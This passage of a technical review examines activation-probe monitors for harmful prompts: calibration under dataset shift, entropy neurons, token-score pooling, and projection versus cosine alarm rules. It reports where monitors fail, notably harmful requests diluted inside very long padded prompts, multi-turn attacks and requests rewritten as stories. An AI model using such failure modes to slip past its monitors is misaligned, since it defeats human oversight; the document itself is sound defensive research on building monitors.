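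*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) shows how large such changes can be. Fomin trains probes on all but one of 18 datasets of ordinary prompts and attacks on language models, then tests them on the one left out. For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.912, compared with 0.996 when the test messages came from the same datasets as the training messages. The best threshold on the probe's probability ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets.

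The best threshold here is the one that gives the highest F1, a measure that combines the share of flagged messages that are malicious with the share of malicious messages that the probe flags. If a probe's probabilities are accurate, this threshold is half the highest F1 it can reach. In one dataset, 37% of the messages were malicious, so flagging everything would give an F1 of 0.54, and with accurate probabilities the best threshold would have been at least 0.27. It was 0.01, so the probe's probabilities were far too low. On other datasets they were too high. The probes gave 17.4% of ordinary emails from the company Enron a probability of malice above 50%, but only 0.4% of the prompts in a collection of harmless instructions.

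The ranking wasn't reliable on every dataset either. Within single datasets, the AUROC ranged from 0.655 to 0.994. Part of the drop in the overall AUROC may also be a calibration problem, because the overall AUROC compares malicious messages from one dataset with harmless ones from another, and each dataset's scores come from a different probe.

Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, trained probes to tell correct medical answers from incorrect ones in four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The AUROC fell by about 0.03 on new medical specialties, by 0.10 on questions in a different style, and by 0.12 and 0.21 on two other collections of exam questions. They describe the raw probabilities as severely miscalibrated. The miscalibration may come as much from training as from the new data,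 because their main probes had only 800 training examples, few enough for logistic regression to make the weight vector too long.

The usual repair is Platt scaling, which fits

p = σ(a × score + c)

to labelled examples from outside the training set. It can correct both the length of the weights (through a) and the offset (through c), and it doesn't change the ranking if a is positive. Temperature scaling is simpler and adjusts only a. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) distinguishes changes in how common each label is from changes in the inputs, because they need different corrections. In the Gaussian example, changing c is enough if harmful messages simply become rarer. The same is true if every projection rises by 1, but an operator would need new labelled examples to discover that this had happened. If the two groups move closer together or spread out, a has to change too.

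A correction fitted to the old data can't help with this. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested temperature scaling on probes for models that interpret images of the Earth. On heavily clouded images, one model's probe had a calibration error (the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies) of 0.400 without temperature scaling and 0.403 with scaling fitted to clear images. These models are very different from language models, but the same limitation should apply to both.

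If one message in a thousand is harmful, a monitor that gives every message a 0.1% probability of being harmful is perfectly calibrated, but it's useless because it doesn't distinguish harmful messages from harmless ones. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* therefore relies mainly on measures that reward a classifier both for calibration and for telling cases apart.

### How models adjust their certainty about the next token

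The mechanism behind the model's certainty about its next token is partly understood, and it works through the norm. After the last layer, the model normalises the activation and multiplies it by a matrix called the unembedding, which gives every possible token a score, or logit. It then exponentiates the logits and rescales the results to sum to 1, which gives the tokens' probabilities. Shrinking all the logits by the same factor keeps the tokens in the same order but makes their probabilities more equal.

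Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, explain how certain neurons do this. A neuron is one entry in the middle of an MLP. When it is active, the MLP adds a multiple of that neuron's output vector to the residual stream. Earlier researchers had noticed a few neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 that had unusually long output vectors but hardly seemed to affect the logits. Gurnee and colleagues named them entropy neurons, because entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. They work in three steps:

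1. The neuron adds a long vector to the activation, along directions that the unembedding almost ignores. In GPT-2 Small, about 12 of the 768 directions are like this.
2. The added vector contributes almost nothing to the logits directly, but it increases the activation's norm.
3. The final layer normalisation divides the activation by its norm, so everything else in the activation shrinks, and so do all the logits.

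Suppose an activation of norm 30 gives three tokens logits of 6, 4 and 2, and therefore probabilities of 87%, 12% and 2%. An entropy neuron adds a vector of length 40 at right angles to it. The norm rises to 50, so the logits shrink to 3.6, 2.4 and 1.2, and the probabilities become 72%, 22% and 7%. The first token is still the most likely, but the model is less confident in it.

Stolfo and colleagues tested this account by setting neurons to their average activation and measuring how much the model's loss changed, both normally and with the normalisation's divisor held fixed. Fixing the divisor made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but for six entropy neurons it removed a substantial part of the effect, and in some cases most of it.

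Entropy neurons seem to act as a hedge against confident mistakes. When the same 100 tokens appear twice in a row, GPT-2 Small becomes very certain about the second copy. Preventing one entropy neuron from rising above its first-copy average reduced the entropy of the model's predictions by up to a further 70%. In ordinary text, the same neuron slightly increases the loss when the model is right, but prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong.

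The same paper found entropy neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B. The most direct confirmation comes from *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025). Disabling the three strongest of these neurons in GPT-2 Medium lowered the entropy by more than 3% but changed the loss by only 0.1%. In a version of the model without layer normalisation, disabling them had almost no effect on the loss. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) reports that some sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B also change the entropy through normalisation, although others in the same ignored directions do very little. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports that a model has largely the same entropy neurons before and after it is trained to be an assistant, so they can't explain why its confidence changes. No one seems to have published a test on the largest current models.

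This mechanism affects monitors that use the cosine. In the example, the added vector doesn't change the projection onto a concept direction that lies outside the ignored directions, but it lowers the cosine by 40%. A cosine monitor at the end of the model, or a projection taken after the final normalisation, would therefore give the same content a lower score when the model's confidence in its next word was lower. A monitor at a middle layer should avoid the problem, because these neurons act only in the last layer.

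### Probes compared with the model's own uncertainty

A model may represent a fact clearly but have low confidence in its next token because the fact can be phrased in several ways. It may also copy a repeated falsehood with near-total confidence.

In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) compared probes with token-level confidence on arithmetic problems of two to four steps. They replaced the answer to an earlier step with a wrong one, such as a number that was off by one or in the wrong unit, and trained probes to detect the change. The probes' AUROC was 0.985 to 0.997 across four models, one of which they also tested in a reasoning mode. The best of six measures based on token probabilities reached 0.57 to 0.69.

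The token-level measures did badly partly because they measure how certain the model is of each token. If an earlier step gives a price as £30 when it should be £24, and the next step adds £5, then "£35" is the natural continuation. The model can be certain of it whether or not its activations carry information about the mistake.

Much of the probes' success must come from which digits and units appear in the text, because an average of the token vectors before any layer had processed them already gave an AUROC of about 0.91. But later layers did better, and the probes still scored above 0.91 on types of error that were missing from their training data, so they probably detect something more general as well.

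The same probes couldn't predict whether the inserted error would turn a correct final answer into a wrong one. Their AUROC was 0.47 to 0.53, which is no better than guessing. Those figures are probably imprecise, because the models in their standard mode solved only 23–31% of the problems even without an inserted error, which left few correct answers that the error could change. Still, they suggest that a high score can be strong evidence that the text contains an error without being evidence that the error will change the final answer.

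*Detection Without Correction* (2026) found the opposite for hallucinations (made-up facts). In every model with more than 410 million parameters, measures of the model's confidence in its output detected hallucinations better than probes did, though probes had the advantage of working before the model had written anything. The two results are compatible because a hallucination is in the model's own answer, so uncertainty about the facts can show up in the probabilities of the tokens that state them. In the arithmetic problems, the error was in text the model only had to continue.

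The wording of the question matters too. In the medical study, the probes beat two measures of output uncertainty by 6 to 11 points of AUROC. But they only matched a third method, in which Mishra and colleagues asked the model whether an answer was correct and measured the probability that the next token was "Yes". That question makes the next token depend on the claim, so the model's certainty about the token measures its belief in the claim.

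Asking models to state their confidence as a number works less well. When Goel and colleagues required this, the answers collapsed to two values, and the error rate was about the same for both. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compares two accounts of where such numbers could come from. The model either derives them from its token probabilities alone or also uses separate signals that are only correlated with those probabilities.

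A probe for the model's confidence would ideally be trained on graded labels. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) trains some of its probes to predict how often a model answers a question correctly across 50 attempts, which is more informative than a single right-or-wrong label. But this frequency measures reliability rather than confidence. A model that gives the same wrong answer 50 times and one that gives 50 different wrong answers both get a label of 0, although the first is presumably much more confident.

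## Salience and the pooling of token scores

A probe can score every token of a message, but the monitor compares a single number with its threshold. Pooling combines the token scores into that number. The pooled number reflects how long and how prominently a concept appears, as well as how strongly any one token indicates it.

Suppose two messages each have 200 tokens. In the first, one token scores 10 and the rest score 0. In the second, every token scores 1. Averaging the scores gives the first message 0.05 and the second 1. Taking the maximum gives them 10 and 1, which reverses their order. The better order depends on the concept. One line asking for a nerve agent should be enough to raise an alarm, but one curt word doesn't make a whole conversation hostile.

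### Common pooling rules

In this table, sₜ is the score of token t, T is the number of tokens, and each sum runs over all tokens. The last-token result assumes that the spike comes earlier in the message.

| Rule | Formula | Spiky | Even | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Σ sₜ / T | 0.05 | 1 | Misses a short harmful passage in a long text |
| Maximum | max sₜ | 10 | 1 | One stray token sets off the alarm |
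| Last token | s_T | 0 | 1 | Misses content that the final activation no longer reflects |
| Softmax-weighted | Σ aₜsₜ, where aₜ = exp(sₜ) / Σ exp(sᵤ) | 9.9 | 1 | A few keywords outweigh a harmless context |
| Attention | Σ aₜsₜ, where aₜ = exp(mₜ) / Σ exp(mᵤ) | 0 to 10 | 1 | Weights learned on short texts spread too thinly over long ones |
| Moving average | max of (sₜ + … + sₜ₋₁₅) / 16 | 0.63 | 1 | Misses harm scattered in small pieces |

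Softmax weighting gives high-scoring tokens more weight. Before normalization, the spike has a weight of exp(10), or about 22,000, and each of the other 199 tokens has a weight of 1, so the pooled score is close to the maximum. With attention pooling, the probe instead learns to compute a second number for each token, mₜ, that sets the token's weight. The spiky message's pooled score then depends on whether the probe has learned to give the spike a large weight.

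The scores also depend on the length of the moving average's window. With 10 tokens instead of 16, the spiky and even messages would tie at 1. Some monitors use an exponential moving average, eₜ = αsₜ + (1 − α)eₜ₋₁, and take its highest value. With α = 0.5, the spiky message scores 5, so this average suppresses a stray token much less.

A monitor that can interrupt a reply in effect pools token scores by taking their maximum, even if its builder never chose that rule. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) points out that such a system can't retract its decision to stop, so a later drop in the score makes no difference.

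No pooling rule is best on every task. McKenzie and colleagues compared all six on their high-stakes conversations and found that attention, softmax and mean pooling worked best, while last-token pooling was consistently poor. The maximum and the moving average did well mainly on one set of doctor-patient conversations, perhaps because specific words there reveal the stakes. But *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), which looks for environmental, social and governance topics in company-related text, found that last-token pooling was best for environmental topics and the maximum was best for social and governance topics.

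Some monitors pool the activations before scoring them. The order makes no difference with a linear probe and a mean, but it matters with a maximum, because *Measuring Concept Content* takes the maximum of each entry separately. If the probe's weights are (1, 1) and two tokens have the activations (4, 0) and (0, 4), each token scores 4. The pooled activation is (4, 4), which scores 8, although neither token had that activation.

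The order of pooling and scoring also matters for cosines. One of the probes in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2025) pools the activations, then takes the cosine of the result with the average positive example and with the average negative one. A mean of activations gives more influence to those with larger norms. If it includes an attention sink with a norm of 1,000, that one token has as much influence as 50 tokens whose activations each have a norm of 20 and all point the same way. Averaging the tokens' cosines instead would give every token the same weight.

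### Following a concept through a story

In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) tested whether a probe's score follows a concept as it comes and goes. They trained linear probes for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy on pairs of short examples with similar sentence structures. In one pair, a character aims for a million followers in one example and just wants the followers to see a post in the other.

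They then had a language model write 50 stories for each concept. Each story had three paragraphs of ten sentences, and the concept appeared only in the two sentences that joined the paragraphs. After every word, they computed a score from the latest word's activation and another from the mean of all the activations so far.

In Llama-3-8B, the average ambition score from the latest word rose above 0.5 in the two ambitious sentences and fell below it after them. The running mean did not show this pattern because it combined those two sentences with up to 30 unrelated ones. On the short examples, the mean was more accurate than the last token at most layers, and a mean of the token vectors reached 87% accuracy even before any layer had processed them. Someone building a monitor who tested only on short texts could easily choose the mean, even though it fails on long ones.

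The score falls after each ambitious sentence, so it seems to track what the current passage is about, which is closer to salience than to presence. A score for whether ambition had appeared anywhere would have stayed high, because the latest activation can carry information about the whole story so far.

Abdelwahab and colleagues labelled each sentence only for whether it contained the concept, so the experiment can't show whether the score tracks how much of a passage concerns the concept. Their average curves rise and fall gradually, but the curves combine scores from 50 stories and smooth them over ten words. Scores that switched abruptly at different words in different stories would produce similar curves.

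### Attacks hidden in very long prompts

The same dilution was a serious problem for Gemini's misuse monitors. Kramár and colleagues wanted to detect prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. This is difficult because many harmless prompts look similar, such as those that ask how a past breach worked or request a check of code for weaknesses.

They trained most of their probes on about 3,200 examples, nearly all of them short prompts. They then tested them on prompts padded with whole collections of code. The harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens. To make the long attacks, they placed a harmful request at the start, at the end, or just before the last collection of code. These are some of the results:

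| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, exponential moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, switched to maximum after training | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Probe trained with maximum | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
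| Attention within a moving window, then maximum | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a monitor | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The mean fails because a 50-token request makes up only 1/18,000 of a 900,000-token prompt, so even very high scores on those tokens hardly change the average.

Attention pooling fails for a similar reason, because its weights have to sum to 1. Suppose one token's m is 10 higher than every other token's. It gets 96% of the weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens but only 2.4% in a prompt of 900,000. (The paper says at one point that attention probes raise too many alarms on long prompts, but its own results show the reverse.)

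Taking the maximum doesn't dilute high token scores, but each additional token is another chance for a false alarm. The version in the table adds up the maxima from several scoring vectors, called heads. In a probe trained with the maximum, doubling the number of heads to 20 raised the false alarm rate on long harmless prompts to 82%.

The design that Kramár and colleagues selected computes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens, then takes the highest average. Text outside a window can't dilute its average, however long the prompt is, and this average is usually less erratic than a single token's score. The design's success also shows that the activations still carried a usable signal about the attack, so the mean failed because of pooling and not because the model no longer represented the request.

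All of these probes except the linear ones pass each activation through a small neural network before scoring it, so their token scores are not projections. The results are therefore better evidence about pooling than about what a projection measures.

An attention probe trained on long prompts missed 1.3% of long attacks, with 1.2% false alarms, but its training cost 22 times as much. AlphaEvolve, which uses a language model to repeatedly rewrite and improve programs, tried about 2,500 designs and arrived at a form of maximum pooling that missed 4.8% of long attacks, with 1.7% false alarms. The search used some long prompts to compare designs, while the other probes trained on short prompts had no access to long ones. On public datasets without this change in length, ordinary attention pooling was among the best methods, so the more elaborate rules seem worthwhile mainly when real inputs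 differ from the training data.

The selected probe missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns, compared with 14% for Flash, and 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories, compared with 21% for Flash. But it raised fewer false alarms than Flash on harmless questions about security. For short prompts, the rates were 6.7% for the probe and 14.1% for Flash.

Kramár and colleagues combine all these rates into one weighted error, in which false alarms on ordinary traffic count most. It was 2.6% for the selected probe, 2.0% for Flash and 6.2% for the linear probe with a mean. The attention probe that missed 88% of long attacks still had an error of only 3.5%, so this summary can hide a severe failure. (The paper says that a missed attack has a weight of 5 and an ordinary false alarm a weight of 50, but the published errors match weights of 2 and 50.)

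Running a probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as running the language model monitors. With two thresholds, so that Flash checks only the prompts with middling scores, the error was lower than with Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars were wide and often overlapped. The paper gives the share of prompts sent to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another, and the lower figure fits the cost better.

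### When harmless talk outscores a harmful request

Padding a harmful request with code lowers its salience without changing its presence or severity. A dangerous topic can also be highly salient in a harmless text. Suppose a 2,000-token essay on a famous poisoning scores 2 at every token. Another message has 1,980 tokens of holiday plans, which score 0, and a 20-token request for help with poisoning someone, which scores 8 at every token. The essay's mean score is 2 and the other message's is 0.08, so the harmless essay scores 25 times higher.

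Taking the maximum would rank the request above the essay, 8 to 2. But if the name of a poison scores 9 somewhere in the essay, the essay ranks higher again. Neither pooling rule can help if the token scores respond to the subject instead of the harm. Deception probes can make a similar mistake on honest text.

He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, provide good evidence that this happens. They trained probes to detect requests about chemical weapons and compared the same set of attacks with different kinds of harmless text. Their main measure is a version of AUROC that covers only false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10% and emphasises the lower ones. Guessing would score about 2%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the results included:

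| Pooling rule | Attacks against random harmless chats | Attacks against harmless chemistry questions |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 55.7% | 30.6% |
| Softmax-weighted | 83.8% | 65.8% |
| Attention | 57.4% | 52.3% |
| Attention within a moving window, then maximum | 77.0% | 64.4% |
| Average of the eight highest windows | 87.6% | 68.0% |

Every rule was worse at separating attacks from harmless chemistry questions than from random chats. The attacks were the same in both comparisons, so some of the chemistry questions must have scored higher than nearly all the random chats. Subject alone doesn't explain this, because most rules separated attacks from chemistry, biology and physics exam questions more easily than from random chats. Length or style may also affect the scores.

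The last row of the table shows the method He and colleagues propose. It averages the token scores over windows of 16 tokens, then averages the eight highest windows. During training, it also penalises uneven window scores in harmless conversations, to make the probe less likely to react to isolated keywords. They don't apply this penalty to harmful conversations, where the evidence may appear in several separate places.

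They describe the method as requiring several windows to support an alarm, but the windows overlap, so a single token can appear in 16 of them. In the spiky message, the eight highest windows could all contain the same token, and their average would be 0.63, the same as a single window gives. The rule alone therefore doesn't require evidence from separate parts of the text.

The gains also varied. In the chemistry tests, averaging the top windows scored 81.0% for Llama, compared with 78.9% for an earlier method, a difference within the variation between training runs. On a difficult set of biology conversations, the full method scored 68.3% and the next best method 53.5%, so the different training seems to help there.

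He et al. acknowledge that their probes still struggle with long expert conversations full of technical terms. Such a conversation can produce high scores over many consecutive windows, just as a long harmful one can. Pooling can reduce the effect of one alarming word, but it can't distinguish sustained harmless discussion from sustained harmful discussion if the token scores are the same.

### Whether a token's score measures salience

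*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) includes heatmaps that colour each token of a text by its score. Training labels usually apply to a whole message, so the scores of individual tokens depend partly on how the builder pooled them during training. A heatmap may therefore not show where the concept is most prominent.

If the builder averages the token scores, training rewards a high score on every token of a harmful message, even on words like "the". The probe can often produce these high scores because the activation for "the" may carry information about the surrounding text. The heatmap could then show harm across the whole message when only one sentence is harmful. If the builder takes the maximum score instead, each example adjusts the probe only through its highest-scoring token. The probe then needs to detect only one token that indicates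 harm in each harmful message, so a low score elsewhere is weak evidence that the concept is absent there.

The Gemini results suggest that token scores that work well under one pooling rule can't simply be reused under another. With maximum pooling at test time, a probe trained with attention pooling raised false alarms on 44% of long harmless prompts, compared with 7.8% for a probe trained with maximum pooling.

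*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a training method that should give scores a clearer local meaning. The paper's probe for monitoring Anthropic's models has to judge a reply while the model is still writing it, but each training label covers the whole conversation. The method averages scores over windows of 16 tokens, so that one stray token can't make the whole conversation look harmful, and gives the highest-scoring windows the most weight in training. The probe is then not penalized heavily for giving low scores to the harmless opening of a conversation that later becomes harmful.

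Even a score with a local meaning may measure evidence for a concept instead of the concept's salience. The food delivery question that the high-stakes probe got wrong contained the word "emergency" but wasn't mainly about an emergency. The story experiment is better evidence that a score can measure salience. So is Gangloff's finding that adding one sentence raised both the reading for a mathematical concept and another model's rating of how much the text was about that concept.

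A stronger test would keep a harmful request fixed, vary how much of the surrounding text is about it, and record the token scores before pooling. If only the pooled score changed, the pooling rule would be responsible. If the scores on the request's own tokens also changed, the model's representation of the request would depend on its prominence, and changing the pooling rule would not fully remove the effect.

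## Monitor designs that treat presence and intensity separately

Most monitors use one number both to decide whether a concept is present and to estimate its intensity. Sparse autoencoders, networks that express an activation as a combination of a few feature directions, used to do the same and underestimated intensity. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) corrected this by using one path through the network to decide whether a feature is present and another to estimate its intensity.

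### Gated sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder approximates an activation h as

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

where b is a constant vector, each d is a feature direction of length 1, and each f is that feature's size, which is zero for most features on any one token. A standard encoder computes all the sizes in one step:

f = ReLU(W(h − b) + c)

Each row of W measures one feature, c holds an offset for each feature, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus λ times the sum of the feature sizes. This penalty is meant to keep most features at zero, but it also pushes the remaining ones towards smaller values.

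Suppose only one feature is present, with a true size of a. Training then minimises (a − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = a − λ/2. With λ = 1, a feature of size 1 comes out as 0.5 and a feature of size 6 as 5.5. This effect, called shrinkage, distorts weak features the most. The larger feature is 6 times the size of the smaller one but appears 11 times as large.

The gated version splits the encoder in two:

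f = 1[W_gate(h − b) + c_gate > 0] ⊙ ReLU(W_mag(h − b) + c_mag)

The bracket equals 1 for features whose gate value is above zero and 0 for the rest, so it determines which features are active. The second part estimates their sizes. Each row of W_mag is the matching row of W_gate multiplied by a positive number, so for each feature both paths use the same direction and differ only in scale and offset.

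Training applies the sparsity penalty only to the gate, because only the gate has to be sparse. A small change in the weights usually leaves the gate's on-off decision unchanged and so provides no gradient, so the penalty is applied to the positive part of the gate value. Another loss term trains these gate values to reconstruct the activation by themselves, using a frozen copy of the feature directions. The penalty does not apply to the scale and offset of the size path, so they can correct the shrinkage it causes.

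In tests on models with up to 7 billion parameters, the sizes were no longer systematically too small, and the gated version needed about half as many active features for similar reconstruction quality. Better sizes explain only a small part of this gain. When Rajamanoharan and colleagues froze a standard autoencoder's directions and corrected only its sizes, most of the gap remained, so the gated version must also have learned better directions. Letting the two paths use different directions made the results slightly worse, so one direction seems to be enough for both when the goal is reconstruction. It may not be enough when the goal is to judge how severe a harm is.

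### What "active" means

Because the two paths share a direction, the gated encoder is equivalent to a single reading z followed by a function called JumpReLU, which returns z if it exceeds a threshold θ and zero otherwise. The table compares this with two ordinary encoders:

| Reading | ReLU | ReLU with an offset of −3 | JumpReLU with θ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
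| 6 | 6 | 3 | 6 |

If the reading of 2 is only interference from other features, the plain ReLU wrongly keeps it. The offset removes it but also subtracts 3 from every other reading. JumpReLU removes it and leaves the others unchanged. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) describes this as separating deciding whether a feature is active from estimating its size.

In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) train the threshold directly and add a fixed penalty λ to the loss for each active feature, whatever its size. If a single feature of size a is present, leaving it out adds a² to the error and including it adds λ to the penalty, so the best threshold is √λ, or 3 when λ = 9. In general, training moves the threshold until including a feature right at the threshold reduces the reconstruction error by λ on average.

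"Active" therefore means that a feature improves the reconstruction by enough to outweigh the sparsity penalty. It doesn't mean that the message is harmful, because the training doesn't measure harm. A researcher can raise λ to get fewer active features, and a danger feature may then go from active to inactive on the same message. At the other extreme, *Jumping Ahead* reports that a few features are active on more than 10% of tokens, which would make them useless as alarms.

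An inactive feature isn't good evidence that a concept is absent either. O'Neill and colleagues recount that Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but a 34-million-feature autoencoder had features for only about 60% of the boroughs.

A 2026 variant also allows negative sizes. Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, start from the projection t of the centred activation onto a feature's direction. They compute a gate value π = αt + β and compare it with two thresholds:

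- If π > δ⁺, the size is ReLU(g⁺t + c).
- If π < −δ⁻, the size is −ReLU(−g⁻t + c).
- Otherwise, the size is zero.

As with JumpReLU, the thresholds decide whether the feature is active but aren't subtracted from its size. The aim is to let one feature cover both "pressure too high" and "pressure too low". In two small models, this design reconstructed activations about as well as a full-size gated autoencoder with twice as many features. But in a blinded check, the two sides of a feature rarely had identifiable opposite meanings, so a strongly negative reading on a danger feature doesn't necessarily mean that a message is especially safe.

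Projections near zero can also carry information. The small puzzle classifier described earlier represents a mention of a country by a projection close to zero on the food direction. A two-sided threshold would set many of those projections to exactly zero and treat the feature as inactive.

### Monitors based on projections and cosines

Published monitors differ in which number they compare with a threshold. *Reactivating Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents SENTINEL, a defence against jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) that uses a raw projection. SENTINEL extracts the parts of a prompt and reply that match in meaning, projects their activations onto a refusal direction of length 1, and averages the results. It stops the reply if the average is more than two standard deviations above the mean for harmless prompts.

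Setting the threshold in standard deviations matters because raw projections have no common scale. *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026) reports that the gap between self-harm and other texts varied by orders of magnitude across models and datasets, reaching 6,767 for one small Gemma model. The paper divides each gap by a standard deviation before comparing models.

HERALD, introduced in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026), uses cosines instead. It fits a separate harm direction at every layer and takes the cosine between that direction and the last token's activation. For harmful prompts, the cosine tends to rise steadily from near zero in the early layers to 0.4 or more in the late ones, while for harmless prompts it stays flat or fluctuates. A small network then classifies the prompt from seven properties of the cosine's curve across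 layers, such as its final value, its total rise and the layer at which it first passes a cut-off.

They also tested the same system with projections. The F1 scores were:

| Input to the classifier | Llama-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw dot product | 84.5 | 84.0 | 87.5 |
| Projection onto a direction of length 1 | 85.1 | 84.8 | 88.0 |
| Cosine | 86.3 | 86.3 | 89.3 |

The cosine beats the projection by 1.2 to 1.5 points. This system compares readings from different layers, and activation norms grow with depth, so a projection could rise through the layers even if the activation's angle to the harm direction never changed. The cosine removes that effect, which is a good reason to use it for a curve across layers. The gain is therefore only weak evidence that cosines work better at a single layer.

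A third kind of monitor, the cosine probe that Tyagi and Heimersheim test, subtracts the activation's cosine with the average negative example, ā⁻, from its cosine with the average positive one, ā⁺. This can be rewritten as

score = (h/‖h‖) · (ā⁺/‖ā⁺‖ − ā⁻/‖ā⁻‖)

The second bracket is a fixed vector, so the score is the cosine with one direction, multiplied by a constant. However, that direction can be very different from difference-in-means. In the earlier example with averages of (1, 2) and (4, 6), the two directions are 83 degrees apart because the averages differ mostly in length, which this method removes. The two averages score only −0.008 and 0.008. Real activations may be less extreme, but it would be wise to centre them first.

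Tyagi and Heimersheim trained probes on spam emails and on dishonest answers, with as few as one real positive example, and had a language model write more of the spam. Adding the synthetic spam helped linear probes moderately, with the benefit tapering off as the share of synthetic text grew, but made cosine probes much worse. When the total is 20 times the number of real examples, 95% of the positive average comes from synthetic ones, and Tyagi and Heimersheim suggest that repetitive examples skew that average. Logistic regression is probably less sensitive because examples it already classifies confidently have little influence on its weights. This is a reason to prefer a linear probe when the data are mostly synthetic, but it doesn't settle whether a monitor should divide by the norm, because it concerns only how each probe learns its direction.

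### Four rules applied to the same activations

A monitor could also require both a large projection and a large cosine, or raise an alarm for either. Applied to the four activations from earlier, with cut-offs of 5 for the projection and 0.2 for the cosine, the rules give:

| | Norm | Projection | Cosine | Projection above 5 | Cosine above 0.2 | Both | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 6 | 0.3 | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm |
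| B | 60 | 6 | 0.1 | Alarm | – | – | Alarm |
| C | 20 | 2 | 0.1 | – | – | – | – |
| D | 8 | 4 | 0.5 | – | Alarm | – | Alarm |

All four rules are really cut-offs on the projection, and they differ only in how the cut-off depends on the norm. Requiring both conditions uses the higher of the two cut-offs, and accepting either uses the lower:

| Rule | Projection needed | What it may miss | What it may wrongly flag |
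|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | 5 | Short activations that point closely along the concept direction, like D | Long activations that extend mostly in other directions, like B |
| Cosine | 0.2 × norm | A concept that appears alongside a lot of other content, like B | Short activations that a little interference can turn, like D |
| Both | The higher cut-off | B and D | Only what both single rules would flag, like A |
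| Either | The lower cut-off | Only what both single rules would miss, like C | B and D |

Interference from other features is more likely to cause a false alarm when the activation is short. Suppose it adds 2 units along the danger direction to an activation with no danger in it. If the rest of the activation has a length of 6.9, as D's does, the cosine rises from 0 to 0.28 and triggers the alarm. If the rest has a length of 59.7, as B's does, the cosine rises only to 0.03.

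At a given norm, the cosine and the projection rise and fall together, so if one tracks degree, the other does too. The evidence therefore doesn't support treating the cosine as a test for presence and the projection as a measure of intensity, with the "both" rule checking for each. If D is a false alarm, the "both" rule helps because it sets a stricter standard for short activations, not because it detects a separate sign of danger.

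For yes-or-no detection, the choice of rule may matter little, because Aparin and Gaintseva found that dividing by the norm barely changed probe accuracy.

### Comparisons at the same false-positive rate

A fair comparison of these rules requires thresholds that give each one the same false-positive rate. If the projection rule and the cosine rule each flag 1% of harmless messages, then at the same thresholds the "either" rule flags between 1% and 2%, and the "both" rule flags at most 1%. The "either" rule would then catch at least as many harmful messages as the others simply because it flags more messages.

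The closest published test is by Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*. It covers 12 models with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters and fits each method on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. These are the averages:

| Method | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Projection, direction optimised for ranking | 0.982 | 79.7% |
| Projection, difference-in-means | 0.975 | 70.6% |
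| Angle, direction optimised for ranking | 0.962 | 60.7% |

The AUROCs were nearly equal, but the best projection caught 19 percentage points more of the harmful prompts than the angle did. It did better than the angle in all 12 models, and difference-in-means did better in 11. The results for individual models are imprecise because 1% of the harmless test prompts is only seven or eight.

The test also changes the reference direction along with the score formula. The angle method starts from the average harmless activation and looks for a direction that harmful prompts lie further from than harmless ones. The direction it finds is on average 21 degrees from its starting point and 73 degrees from the difference-in-means direction. The angle therefore measures how far a prompt departs from normal, while the projection measures how far it extends towards harm. Llorente-Saguer also chose the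 layer for each model by how well the difference-in-means projection worked there, which favours the projections.

The angle did much better in the Qwen2.5 models, where its AUROC stayed above 0.95 across layers 2 to 20 while the projections' fell below 0.80. An attention sink may be part of the reason. The method takes the maximum of each entry over all tokens, so one token with enormous values could swamp the differences between prompts. Llorente-Saguer concludes that the angle complements the projection, but none of the six strategies in the study combines them.

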